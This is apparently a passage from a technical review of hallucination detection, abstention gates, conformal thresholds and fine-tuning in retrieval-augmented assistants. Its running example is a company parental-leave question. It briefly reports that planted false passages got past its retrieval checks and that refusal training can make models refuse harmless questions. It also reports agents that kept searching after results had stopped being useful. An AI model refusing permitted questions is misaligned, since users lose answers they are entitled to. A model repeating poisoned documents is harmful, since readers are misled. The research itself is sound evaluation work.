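A claim can pass this check without answering the question. Asked about parental leave for contractors in Portugal, the assistant might write "Employees in Portugal receive 140 days of parental leave" and cite the policy that says so. The citation is accurate and the score is 100%, but the policy covers employees, not contractors. The assistant might also write "Contractors receive 30 days" and cite the Spanish policy. The passage does give contractors 30 days and the claim names no country, so a checker given only the claim and the passage may accept it, because only the question mentions Portugal.

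The remedy is to check the question and answer together. Soudani and colleagues count an answer as supported only if the passages imply that it is the correct answer to that question. In the second example, the checker would look for support for "Contractors in Portugal receive 30 days" and find none. It must also reject answers that the passages neither support nor contradict. The Spanish policy doesn't contradict the statement about Portugal, so a checker that looks only for contradictions would accept it.

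Soudani and colleagues used this kind of check to adjust other uncertainty measures, lowering them when the passages supported the answer and raising them otherwise. With MiniCheck as the checker and Llama 2 7B as the model, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions, from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA.

Comparing vectors takes less compute than judging support, but it has the same weakness as similarity search. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) builds a graph for each answer, linking its sentences to any passage with a cosine similarity of at least 0.4. The graph also links the passages to the question and to each other. An answer scores higher if more of its sentences have links. In tests on RAGTruth, supported answers by three Llama 2 models scored slightly higher on average than hallucinated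 ones, but for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the hallucinated answers scored higher. One false answer by GPT-4, about cleaning under laptop keys, got the top score because its wording closely followed the passages.

Shen concludes that this kind of consistency can't serve as a warning sign for every model. The test set probably contains only about 18 hallucinated answers from the two GPT models, so their reversal could be partly chance. But the overall AUROC was 0.556, barely better than guessing, so a company would have little reason to use the method with any of these models.

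### Results on RAGTruth and similar tests

RAGTruth contains 17,790 human-labeled answers by six models from 2023. The usual measure on it is F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged answers that really contain a hallucination, with recall, the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared detectors on the question-answering part of RAGTruth and on TRIVIA+, their own set of 3,224 answers with much longer contexts. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prompt asking whether the context supported the answer. The researchers also trained Mistral 7B as a detector on labeled examples:

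| Detector | Precision, RAGTruth | Recall, RAGTruth | F1, RAGTruth | F1, TRIVIA+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement among samples (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Judge model | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Trained Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

On RAGTruth, about half of the judge's warnings were false alarms, and the judge missed one in seven hallucinated answers. The scores imply that roughly 18% of the test answers contained a hallucination, so a detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of about 0.31. SelfCheckGPT did only slightly better.

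Hu and colleagues report higher scores for a detector that uses their method of tracing which earlier text each token depends on. Its F1 on RAGTruth was 76.6% for answers by Llama 2 7B and 81.8% for answers by Llama 2 13B. But more than half of the smaller model's answers contain hallucinations, so flagging every answer would already give an F1 of about 68%. Doing the same for the larger model would give about 57%, which makes the second result more impressive. The method takes a lot of computing time because it has to trace the calculation behind every token.

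The way researchers create and label errors can also inflate scores. In HaluEval, another common test, GPT-3.5 was instructed to write false answers, and Chen and colleagues' trained detector reached an F1 of 0.996 on them. On TRIVIA+, a judge with three examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.93 when a language model supplied the labels, but 0.69 with human labels. Individual human annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so the researchers collected several opinions on each answer.

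### Performance on unfamiliar documents

The data a model lacks is most likely to be in specialized or private documents, but most detectors are trained on public questions and encyclopedia articles. Probes usually lose accuracy on material that differs from their training data. In tests by Tan and colleagues, training a probe on one of two datasets and testing it on the other lowered its average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.75. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes a probe trained on two sets of questions and tested on a third. It clearly outperformed a simpler probe on only one of the three sets.

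Huq and colleagues ran their probes on RAGTruth without further training. Accuracy was high, at 84–92%, but the average F1 score across the two possible verdicts was only 0.63–0.65. Together, these imply an F1 of about 0.3 to 0.4 for the rarer verdict, presumably the one that should trigger a warning.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports the most encouraging transfer result, using probes that read the vectors of a separate model, not the one that wrote the answer. They had an AUROC of 0.84–0.94 on HaluEval questions without training on them. However, the errors in HaluEval are the artificial ones that Chen and colleagues found easy to detect, and transfer to dialogue and summaries was weaker. The F1 was 0.40 on answers by two models that hallucinated only about 10% of the time. The paper makes no claim about medicine, law or finance.

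A probe's readings can even reverse on a kind of statement it wasn't trained on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes for different kinds of true and false statements in Llama 3.3 70B. Each probe worked almost perfectly on the kind it was trained on, but one had an AUROC of about 0.28 on another kind, so it tended to rate false statements as truer than true ones. Training on all the kinds together restored high scores, which suggests that a company could improve a probe by adding examples from its own documents.

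Judge models need no such training, and they seem to handle longer documents better. On TRIVIA+, the judge's F1 fell from 0.71 for contexts under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for those over 5,000, while the trained Mistral detector's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. ReDeEP, which relies on attention, couldn't process 14–22% of the answers because their contexts were too long.

None of these studies used a company's private documents. A developer can run a small test on their own by taking questions that the knowledge base answers, removing the documents with the answers, and counting how often each detector gives a warning. The remaining documents should include near misses, such as the policy for contractors in Spain, because a detector that warns only when the remaining text is unrelated would pass a test without them.

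## Deciding whether to answer, search again or decline

A signal such as "insufficient context" or "62% confident" has no effect until the developer programs the system to act on it. The simplest approach is to give the answer if the signal passes a threshold and otherwise reply that the system doesn't know. A system that used only the sufficiency label would discard many correct answers about public facts.

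### Selective generation

Joren and colleagues' method, selective generation, uses the model's confidence in its answer and the sufficiency label to decide whether to answer. To measure the confidence of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, they asked each model for its two most likely answers and the probability of each, then kept the higher probability. FLAMe, the smaller rater, produced the label by rating the context in pieces of 1,600 tokens. If any piece was sufficient, the whole context counted as sufficient.

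A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines the two signs into an estimated probability that the answer is wrong:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(w₀ + w₁c + w₂s)).

Here *c* is the confidence, and *s* is 1 for sufficient context and 0 for insufficient. The developer fits the weights to questions whose answers someone has checked. With invented weights of w₀ = −2, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1.5, an answer with 80% confidence has a 13% chance of being wrong if the context is sufficient and a 40% chance if it isn't. If the developer accepts a risk of up to 35%, the system declines in the second case, but it would still answer from insufficient context at 95% confidence, where the estimated risk is 30%.

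The threshold determines coverage, the share of questions that the system answers. For 70% coverage, the developer ranks past questions by P(wrong) and sets the threshold so that the 70% with the lowest values pass. Selective accuracy, the share of answered questions that the system gets right, usually rises as coverage falls.

Joren and colleagues compared this gate with one that used confidence alone. Adding the sufficiency label raised selective accuracy by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B. On HotpotQA, the gain was over 10% for Gemma at the strictest thresholds and over 5% for Gemini at about 70% coverage.

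The label did not help for Gemma on MuSiQue, where the regression gave it a weight of zero. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, and the researchers suggest that its confidence alone predicted most of the errors. Reading the context in pieces may also have made the label less useful. A MuSiQue question needs several facts, and if they fall in different pieces, no single piece is sufficient.

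The gate works with any model, including commercial ones, because it runs separately from the model that writes the answer. Joren and colleagues also tried to train two small models to refuse, using 2,000 examples, 400 of which paired insufficient context with the answer "I don't know", but the training backfired. On MuSiQue, Mistral's share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%, and its refusals fell from 11.8% to 2.2%.

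### Coverage against accuracy

Suppose a company's assistant receives 1,000 questions. The knowledge base covers 800 of them, and the assistant answers 95% of those correctly. It answers the other 200 from memory and gets 10% of them right. If the assistant always answers, it gets 760 + 20 = 780 right and 220 wrong.

With a gate that stops 90% of the uncovered questions and mistakenly stops 10% of the covered ones, the assistant answers 720 covered questions, 684 of them correctly. It also answers 20 uncovered questions, 2 of them correctly.

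| | Always answer | With the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 780 | 686 |
| Wrong | 220 | 54 |
| Declined | 0 | 260 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 78.0% | 68.6% |
| Coverage | 100% | 74.0% |
| Selective accuracy | 78.0% | 92.7% |

The gate prevents 166 wrong answers but also loses 94 correct ones. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *L* points, the gate improves the total score when 166*L* exceeds 94, or when *L* is above about 0.57. Most companies would probably set the penalty for a wrong answer about parental leave well above that.

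The result depends heavily on how many questions the documents don't cover. If only 50 of the 1,000 were uncovered, the same gate would lose about 95 correct answers to avoid 45 wrong ones. It would be worthwhile only if avoiding one wrong answer mattered more than losing 2.1 correct ones. So a company with a nearly complete knowledge base might be better off without this gate.

The calculation also assumes that the gate's mistakes are unrelated to question difficulty, so that the model would have answered 95% of the wrongly stopped questions correctly. A gate that uses the model's confidence should do better, because it tends to stop the questions the model would get wrong. If the 80 covered questions it stopped included all 40 that the model would have answered wrongly, the break-even point would fall to about 0.29.

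Stopping 90% of uncovered questions is realistic only when the documents don't cover their subjects. The search-score gate that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested let through 91% of answerable questions and stopped 88% of questions from missing articles, but it stopped only 28% of unanswerable questions on a subject the documents covered. If all 200 uncovered questions in the example were on covered subjects, like the one about contractors in Portugal, that gate would leave 706 right answers and 166 wrong ones. Selective accuracy would be 81.0%, and the gate would be worth using only if one error did more harm than about 1.4 correct answers did good.

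Real gates also lose more correct answers for each error they prevent as they become stricter. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) describes a RAG system with a separate model that judges how far to trust the evidence, tested on a version of Natural Questions with biased evidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 52.6% when it answered everything, 62.0% when it declined the least certain 20%, and 78.0% when it declined half. Per 1,000 questions, the first 200 refusals lost about 30 correct answers and prevented 170 errors. The next 300 lost 106 correct answers and prevented 194 errors, which is about three times as many correct answers lost per error prevented.

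These methods offer little protection when the retrieved document is itself false. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis planted passages with wrong answers to 30 questions that a small model had answered correctly. The model then got none of them right and gave the planted answer to 14. Of those 14, 13 passed the search-score gate and two checks against the retrieved passages.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

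A threshold that worked well on 100 past questions may have done so by luck. Conformal methods add a safety margin that turns the past result into a guarantee about future questions, provided those questions come from the same distribution as the past ones.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied this to a model that answers only if enough of its sampled answers agree. The developer takes *n* held-out questions with known answers, which played no part in building the gate. Let k(λ) be the number of them that the system answers wrongly at threshold λ. For an allowed error rate α, the developer chooses the lowest threshold for which

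(k(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 held-out questions and an allowed error rate of 5%, the chosen threshold is the lowest one with at most 49 wrong answers. With fewer than 19 questions, no threshold meets a 5% target, because the calculation adds one to both the error count and the question count, so even zero errors would give a rate above 1/20.

This works because a new question from the same source as the 999 held-out ones is equally likely to be any of the combined 1,000. At the lowest threshold where at most 5% of the 1,000 get a wrong answer, the new question's chance of a wrong answer is therefore at most 5%. The developer can't know in advance how the new question will turn out, so the formula adds 1 to count it as an error. This makes the chosen threshold at least as high as the threshold for all 1,000, and a higher threshold can only remove wrong answers.

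The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of held-out questions, so a threshold chosen from one particular set can miss the target. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used a similar method, with about 50 answerable questions at a time, to set a search-score threshold that at least 90% of answerable questions should pass. Over 2,000 random splits of their data, an average of 91% passed, but at least 90% passed in only 61% of the splits. Some of this variation comes from the test halves, which were as small as the halves used to set the threshold. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also describe methods whose guarantee holds with high probability for a developer's particular set, but these require a larger safety margin.

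A developer should also check which error rate the guarantee limits. The formula above limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. A system that answered only 10 of 100 questions and got 5 of them wrong would meet a 5% limit, although half of its answers were wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that users care more about the second figure, since they can see whether the system answered. Their method uses Bayes' rule:

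P(right | answered) = P(answered | right) · P(right) / P(answered).

In the worked example, 686 of the 780 right answers pass the gate (87.9%), 78% of all answers are right, and the system answers 74% of questions. Its selective accuracy is therefore 0.879 × 0.78 / 0.74, or 92.7%. Xu and colleagues use conformal methods to set a lower limit on P(answered | right) and an upper limit on P(answered), which together give a lower limit on selective accuracy. They estimate P(right) directly from the held-out questions, so a small sample makes the limit less reliable. Their gate averaged 75.0% selective accuracy across six datasets.

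No gate can reach a strict target cheaply if the model is often wrong. A perfect gate would decline only the questions that the model gets wrong. If the model's error rate without a gate is μ and the target for the answers it gives is α, then even that gate has to decline at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all questions. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends calculating this before choosing a method. The assistant in the example has an error rate of 22%, so with a 5% target it must decline at least 17.9% of questions. For the open questions of Natural Questions, which a group of small models got wrong 80.4% of the time on average, a 10% target means declining at least 78.2%.

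All these guarantees depend on new questions resembling the held-out ones. Suppose the company in the example opens an office in Portugal, and the share of questions that its documents don't cover rises from 20% to 40%. With the same model and gate, wrong answers would rise from 5.4% to 6.3% of all questions, and selective accuracy would fall from 92.7% to 89.1%. A threshold chosen to keep wrong answers below 5.5% would no longer do so.

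Thresholds become less reliable when the data changes more. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Kotte also tried thresholds that adjust to feedback, but those results are hard to interpret because the printed formula lowers the threshold after errors, which lets more answers through. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) reports a similar failure outside retrieval, where a threshold set on arithmetic problems with a 5% target error rate led to a 14.8% error rate on word problems.

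Changing the model can have the same effect. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that factuality could fall below the target when the held-out claims came from GPT-4 and the new ones from Qwen3 4B. Geissler and colleagues found that their guarantee for retrieved passages also failed when the search often missed the right passage. A developer therefore needs fresh held-out questions after any substantial change to the users, documents, search or model.

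### Alternatives to refusal

A refusal scores 0 points, but some other action might be worth more. Suppose that it earns *v* points on average, after subtracting its cost. Answering at once is then the better choice only if the probability *p* of being right satisfies p − L(1 − p) > v, or

p > (v + L) / (1 + L).

With *v* = 0, this is the ordinary threshold for answering, which is 50% if an error loses 1 point. Suppose someone in the personnel department would certainly know the answer, and we deduct 0.4 points for their time. Then *v* is 0.6, and the assistant should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right.

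The best alternative depends on what is missing:

| Situation | Action | In the parental-leave example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The documents may use other words | Search again | Try "freelancers" and "Lisbon office" |
| The question has two meanings | Ask the user | Ask which of the two Iberian offices they mean |
| The documents answer part of the question | Give a partial answer | State that contractors get the legal minimum, and that the documents don't give the number |
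| Repeated searches find nothing, and the answer matters | Pass to a person | Send the question and the near misses to the personnel department |

Asking the user helps only if the user has the missing information. An employee can say which office they work in but can't supply a policy that the company hasn't written. Models often miss the cases where asking would help. In RefusalBench, they answered half of the ambiguous single-document questions when they should have declined.

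A partial answer preserves what the search did find, but a hurried reader may mistake a related result for the answer. The model should therefore say that it found no policy for Portugal before mentioning the 30 days for contractors in Spain. The design by Feretzakis and Papaspyridis includes an answer with a caveat and a refusal that shows the evidence, but they tested only plain answers and refusals.

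Passing questions to a person can become expensive. In the worked example, staff would receive 260 of every 1,000 questions, including 94 that the assistant would have answered correctly. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis reserve this option for high-stakes decisions and note that how well it works depends on the reviewer's expertise and the surrounding process.

Searching again is usually the alternative that takes the fewest resources, and researchers have studied it the most. Joren and colleagues suggest using the sufficiency rater after each search to decide whether to retrieve more passages or answer, but some searches will never succeed.

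### When an agent should stop searching

After every search, an agent has to decide whether to continue, up to the developer's step limit. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) finds that agents usually stop when they reach this limit or produce an answer. The strongest agents stop at about the time further searches no longer add evidence.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) tested whether agents give up on a search that has stopped working. The agents had up to eight actions to answer each HotpotQA question, and the researchers replaced some or all of the search results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. When asked separately, the models called these results useless 97–100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven models stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions and otherwise kept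 searching until they ran out of actions.

Telling the models that they had a limit of eight actions didn't fix this. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights mostly waited until the eighth action to answer. When the researchers doubled the limit, these models waited until the sixteenth action and made about twice as many searches without getting more answers right. Writing the stopping rule into the prompt only partly fixed the problem.

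A rule in the surrounding software did work. After the model had judged five consecutive results useless, the software removed every option except answering. The count restarted after a useful result, so a brief failure didn't end the search. The rule raised every model's success rate when the search had failed completely. Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate across all the failure patterns, including the case with no failures, rose from 50.1% to 59.8%.

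However, the test gave no credit for declining. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to answer after five useless results, it was right on 114 of 284 questions, presumably from memory in most cases, and wrong on the other 170. If each wrong answer had lost as many points as a correct one gained, declining all 284 would have scored higher. A closed system such as the parental-leave assistant could use the same rule to end the search, but should then decline. It would also need a stricter judge of which results are useful, because a policy for contractors in Spain looks much more helpful than a paragraph about an unrelated subject.

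Agents can also stop searching too early. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) describes a rule that ends the search once every claim the answer depends on has support. A model lists these claims before the search, and a small checking model then compares each one with the retrieved sentences. For a policy that grants contractors the legal minimum, one claim would cover the policy and another the number of days.

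They tested two sizes of Qwen2.5, with a limit of eight searches. The model with 3 billion weights used all eight on 78–88% of questions. With claims generated from the question alone, the rule cut its searches by 2–18%, depending on the dataset, with little change in accuracy. The model with 7 billion weights nearly always stopped by itself, but on 51–79% of questions it stopped before every claim had support. On 511 such questions from HotpotQA, making it continue until it satisfied the rule or reached the limit raised accuracy from 16.2% to 32.3%. Using all eight searches every time gave 31.1%, so searching further after the rule was satisfied didn't help.

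An agent that follows only this rule won't know when to give up if the fact isn't in the documents, because some claim will always lack support. It therefore also needs a rule for ending a hopeless search, such as a limit on consecutive useless results.

A system can also decline when any claim is unsupported, but this can withhold most of its correct answers. When Roh and Han's smaller model searched all of Wikipedia, every claim was supported for only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions. Accuracy was 39.1% on those questions and 10.9% overall. For every 1,000 questions, a system that answered only the fully supported ones would give about 25 of the 109 correct answers.

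Stopping early is especially risky when someone else decides the order of the results. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents on websites that steer buyers towards certain products. On its hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times, and each time it had stopped on the first of 88 pages and bought an acceptable product instead of the best one.

Training contributes to the opposite problem, searching too much. *SAAS* (2026) describes an agent that was rewarded only for correct final answers. Since an extra search sometimes helped and was never penalized, the agent searched more and more, and its rate of unnecessary further searching rose to about 50%. The paper finds that fixed penalties for searching don't reliably teach an agent when to stop.

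Even commercial research agents, which may run dozens of searches before writing a report, have trouble deciding that no answer exists. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, gave six of them 25 hard questions with an answer and 25 that they had altered so that no answer fitted:

| Agent | Right, answer exists | Declined correctly, no answer exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
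| OpenAI | 28% | 28% |
| Grok | 24% | 8% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 32% |
| Gemini | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen | 0% | 72% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% |

Each agent had two attempts per question and needed only one success. The agents from Qwen and Salesforce appear cautious, but they answered none of the answerable questions correctly, so their refusals are weak evidence of whether an answer exists. The researchers chose difficult questions, and developers have since updated these products, so the percentages are better evidence of the trade-off than of how current agents perform.

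### How an early false statement steers later searches

An agent writes each query partly from its own notes, so a false note can misdirect everything that follows. Suppose the parental-leave agent finds the policy for contractors in Spain and notes that it covers the whole Iberian region. It might then search for how contractors in Spain apply for their 30 days and whether the leave is paid. These searches would return accurate passages. A limit on useless results would not stop the agent, because every result would look useful, and the final answer would cite several real documents.

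Zhan and colleagues looked for this pattern by splitting the agents' recorded work into single claims and actions, then checking each against the sources and the earlier steps. Only 0.2–1.8% of actions rested on an earlier false or unsupported claim. But when errors spread in the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the original errors came from the first third of the work. Some of this skew would appear by chance, since an early error has more later steps that could repeat it. The researchers also linked errors partly by similar meaning, so an earlier error may match a later one without having caused it.

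The agents also used passages from later searches much less than passages from early ones, even when the later passages were more relevant to the question. A correction found late might therefore have little effect on an answer the agent had already begun to build.

Zhan and colleagues recommend correcting errors early, though they didn't test a way to do it. The agent could check each note against its source before using it in a query. In the example, it would find no sentence that extends the Spanish policy to Portugal, so it could drop the note and return to the original question.

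## Filling the gap by adding documents or retraining the model

Declining a question prevents a wrong answer but doesn't help the person who asked. If staff keep asking about parental leave for contractors in Portugal, somebody has to decide what those contractors get, write it down and upload it. Developers also try training the model on the company's documents, or training it to decline when it lacks the information to answer.

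### Finding what the knowledge base lacks

A company can find many gaps before its staff do, because most questions about its rules are predictable. A short audit could go like this:

1. List the expected questions by combining whatever the rules vary by. Five benefits, two countries and two types of contract already give 20 questions.
2. Run each question through the live search, and have a sufficiency rater judge the passages.
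3. When the rater rejects the passages, look for the answer by hand, including under other names. If a document has it, the search needs the repair.
4. Every month, collect the questions that the assistant declined or got wrong, group them by subject and count them.
5. Give every document an owner and a review date, and every gap a person who has to fill it.

The rater that Joren and colleagues tested suits the second step because it doesn't need the correct answers. On 115 cases, it missed about four gaps and wrongly flagged about four questions that the documents did answer. At those rates, an audit of 200 questions with 40 real gaps would flag about 37 of the gaps and about 10 answerable questions, few enough to read in an afternoon.

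The questions should come from people who know the business. Language models can also write them from the documents, which avoids the expense of writing and labeling them by hand. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) points out that nobody had systematically checked how reliable such generated test sets are. For an audit, the more basic problem is that a question written from a document always has its answer in the documents, so it can test the search but can't reveal a missing policy.

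For parental leave, the audit might produce this table (the counts are invented):

| Who is asking | What the search returns | Verdict | Declined or wrong last quarter | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees, Portugal | A policy with 140 days, reviewed this year | Covered | 1 | Review again next year |
| Contractors, Spain | A policy with 30 days, last reviewed three years ago | Overdue | 0 | The owner confirms or replaces it |
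| Employees, Spain | A policy that grants "the legal minimum" | Partly covered | 6 | Add the number of days |
| Contractors, Portugal | The policies for employees in Portugal and contractors in Spain | Missing | 14 | The personnel department decides on a policy |

The second row could show zero even if the Spanish policy is out of date. The assistant would repeat the policy fluently, the rater would accept it, and nobody would complain until a contractor took the wrong number of days off. Only a review date would catch the error. The 14 in the last row is probably too low as well, because it leaves out every time the assistant guessed 30 days and the user believed it, so someone should also check a sample of the answers that drew no complaint.

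Filling the last row could take months if the company hasn't decided on a policy. In the meantime, it can upload a notice saying that no policy exists yet for contractors in Portugal and naming the person to ask. The search should rank this notice near the top, and the model can repeat it. Models are much better at repeating what a document states than at detecting what it leaves out, so this looks like a very easy fix, although none of the studies discussed here tests it.

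### What fine-tuning on new facts does

Continued pretraining resumes next-token prediction on text from a particular field. Fine-tuning usually trains the model on example questions with the desired answers. Both can teach a model new facts and vocabulary, but neither can supply a policy that nobody has written. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that facts in the weights are expensive to update and hard to trace to a source. If a leave allowance rises from 20 days to 30, someone can replace the document in minutes, but updating a retrained model takes another round of training.

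Fine-tuning on new facts can also damage what a model already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this in PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked it each question repeatedly with ten different prompts, and called a fact unknown if it never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned it on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other facts.

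The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and it got worse at the test questions as it learned them. A simple formula fitted its test accuracy well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · K/N − 8.3 · U/N,

where *N* is the number of training examples, and *K* and *U* are the numbers of known and unknown ones that the model has learned so far. If half of the examples are unknown, learning all of those costs about 4 points. The extreme case was much worse. After the model had fully learned a training set of unknown facts only, it could answer just 55.8% of the test questions that it had always got right before. After equally long training on facts it had partly known, it could still answer 97.5% of them.

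Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm, mainly because the model hadn't yet learned the new facts, so it doesn't help a company that is retraining a model to add new facts.

Company policies may be close to the worst case, since all of them are new to the model. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study, and taught Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model, facts about some of them. They then fine-tuned it on data in which every fact about one of these attributes was new. Its accuracy on the facts it already knew about that attribute fell by more than half, and it got worse on the other attributes and on real facts from Wikidata. A small number of new facts did more damage when the training set had no familiar facts of the same type.

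The errors spread mostly to tasks with similar wording. Performance fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar words but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words. A model fine-tuned on leave policies might therefore learn to give a number for any question of the form "How many days do … receive?", including the question that has no answer.

Dang and colleagues traced part of the harm to the fine-tuned models paying less attention to the person's name in the question. They also found a fairly easy remedy, which was to use known facts for the last 20% of the training data. This brought accuracy on the invented people close to that of a model trained only on known facts.

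### Fine-tuning compared with retrieval

Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, compared the two approaches on BMW's car manuals and internal quality tickets, using two OpenAI models and two Llama models. RAG was more accurate than fine-tuning. Each request cost more, but the total cost was lower because people had less work to redo. They calculated the expected cost of getting one right answer as

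cost = (G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)) / (1 − R(1 − S)).

*G* is the cost of running the system once, *V* the cost of checking its answer, and *H* the cost of having a person find the answer instead. *S* is the probability that the system is right, and *R* is the probability that the user tries again after a wrong answer.

The cost equals *H* when S = (G + V)/H, whatever the value of *R*. With the paper's figures of $0.10 for a check and $1 for a person's answer, a system that is right less than about 10% of the time costs more than having no system. On the quality tickets, a model without documents or fine-tuning cost $1.43 per answer.

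The formula assumes that the person who checks an answer always notices when it's wrong. A checker may well miss an error in something like a number of leave days, so errors probably cost more than the formula implies. The study also compared only two ways of delivering knowledge that a company has, and left out questions whose answers were in neither the training data nor the documents.

In a medical test, by contrast, further training raised accuracy more than adding documents did. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) used 1,273 exam questions to compare Gemma 3 4B with MedGemma 4B, a version that Google trained further on medical material. Gemma got 46.4% right and MedGemma 53.3%. Adding passages changed these figures to 47.3% and 51.4%, and neither change was statistically significant. The passages corrected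 156 of Gemma's wrong answers but made 145 of its right ones wrong.

The exam questions mostly require a diagnosis or a next step, and the passages were explanations written for a different exam, so many of them probably lacked the information needed. A 4-billion-weight model may also struggle to use three extra passages while it works out a diagnosis. I expect neither problem to matter much for questions about leave days, which one correct line can answer. MedGemma also came from a large training effort, so its results don't predict what a company would get from fine-tuning on a few hundred files.

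The best case for training comes from Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*. Earlier methods had a language model rewrite the source documents many times and then trained on the result, but their accuracy leveled off about 4.6% below that of RAG. Han and colleagues mixed rewritten documents with generated questions and explained answers, and this kept improving as they added more text. They tested two models with 8 billion weights on stories, medical records and financial reports:

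| Test and model | RAG alone | Training alone | Training and RAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, Llama | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| Stories, Qwen | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| Medical records, Llama | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| Medical records, Qwen | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| Financial reports, Llama | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| Financial reports, Qwen | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Training alone beat RAG in five of the six cases, usually by a small margin, and combining the two did best in all six. The generated questions seem to teach the model both the facts themselves and how to recall facts, since even questions about unrelated medical records improved its results on the stories.

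The researchers estimated that, to match RAG on the stories, a model with 14 billion weights would need 102 times as much generated text as the originals contained, and one with 1.7 billion weights would need 813 times as much. Their most compute-intensive run would take at least 18.5 hours on a single H100, a chip for AI training. Most companies could afford that, but repeating it for every policy change would be awkward. The tests on stories and medical records were multiple-choice and had no option to decline, so they don't show whether the trained models would make things up when a document is missing.

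Other results suggest that the form of the training text matters. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes an earlier rewriting method that raised a Llama model's accuracy when answering without documents from 39.5% to 56.2%, which was over 80% of the improvement from RAG. In *Wnuan* (2026), a system for company documents, training on questions and answers made from the documents beat training on fixed-length stretches of text by roughly 27 to 35 points, though the two runs had different computing budgets. Han and colleagues also found that leaving out details such as a document's title or the company's name lowered accuracy. For leave policies, every training example should therefore name the country and the type of contract.

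### Training a model to decline

The obvious way to teach a model to say "I don't know" is to put that reply in its training examples. This is the approach that backfired for Joren and colleagues, who trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared three versions of their 2,000 examples: one with only correct answers, and two in which 400 examples had "I don't know" instead, chosen either at random or from those with insufficient context. The results on MuSiQue were:

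| Training | Llama declined | Llama wrong | Mistral declined | Mistral wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain RAG) | 53.6% | 26.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Correct answers only | 31.4% | 39.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| 20% "I don't know", random | 37.2% | 36.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
| 20% "I don't know", insufficient context | 38.8% | 36.2% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

Both models declined to answer more often after training that included "I don't know" examples than after training on correct answers only, but still less often than with no training. The pattern was the same on HotpotQA.

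The rest of the training set may have counteracted the examples that taught the model to say "I don't know". About 55% of the MuSiQue questions tested had insufficient context. If the training questions were similar, about 1,100 of the 2,000 should have had "I don't know" as the answer, but at least 700 of those taught the model to answer anyway.

Gekhman and colleagues had more success with a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model. They replaced the answer to each unknown fact with "I don't know", and the model then declined 41% of the test questions. Wrong answers fell from 57% to 22% of all questions, while right answers fell only from 43% to 36%. That experiment used a different model and no documents, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

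Refusal training can also make a model decline too often. Badhe and colleagues cite studies in which heavy training of this general kind made models refuse obscure but harmless questions. Zhou and colleagues compared several versions of refusal training on Qwen2.5 7B. One, R-tuning, trains the model to decline questions it can't answer from memory. The others add passages to the training examples and train the model to answer whenever the passages support an answer. If the passages are irrelevant, the model is trained to answer only if it could do so from memory, and otherwise to say "I don't know".

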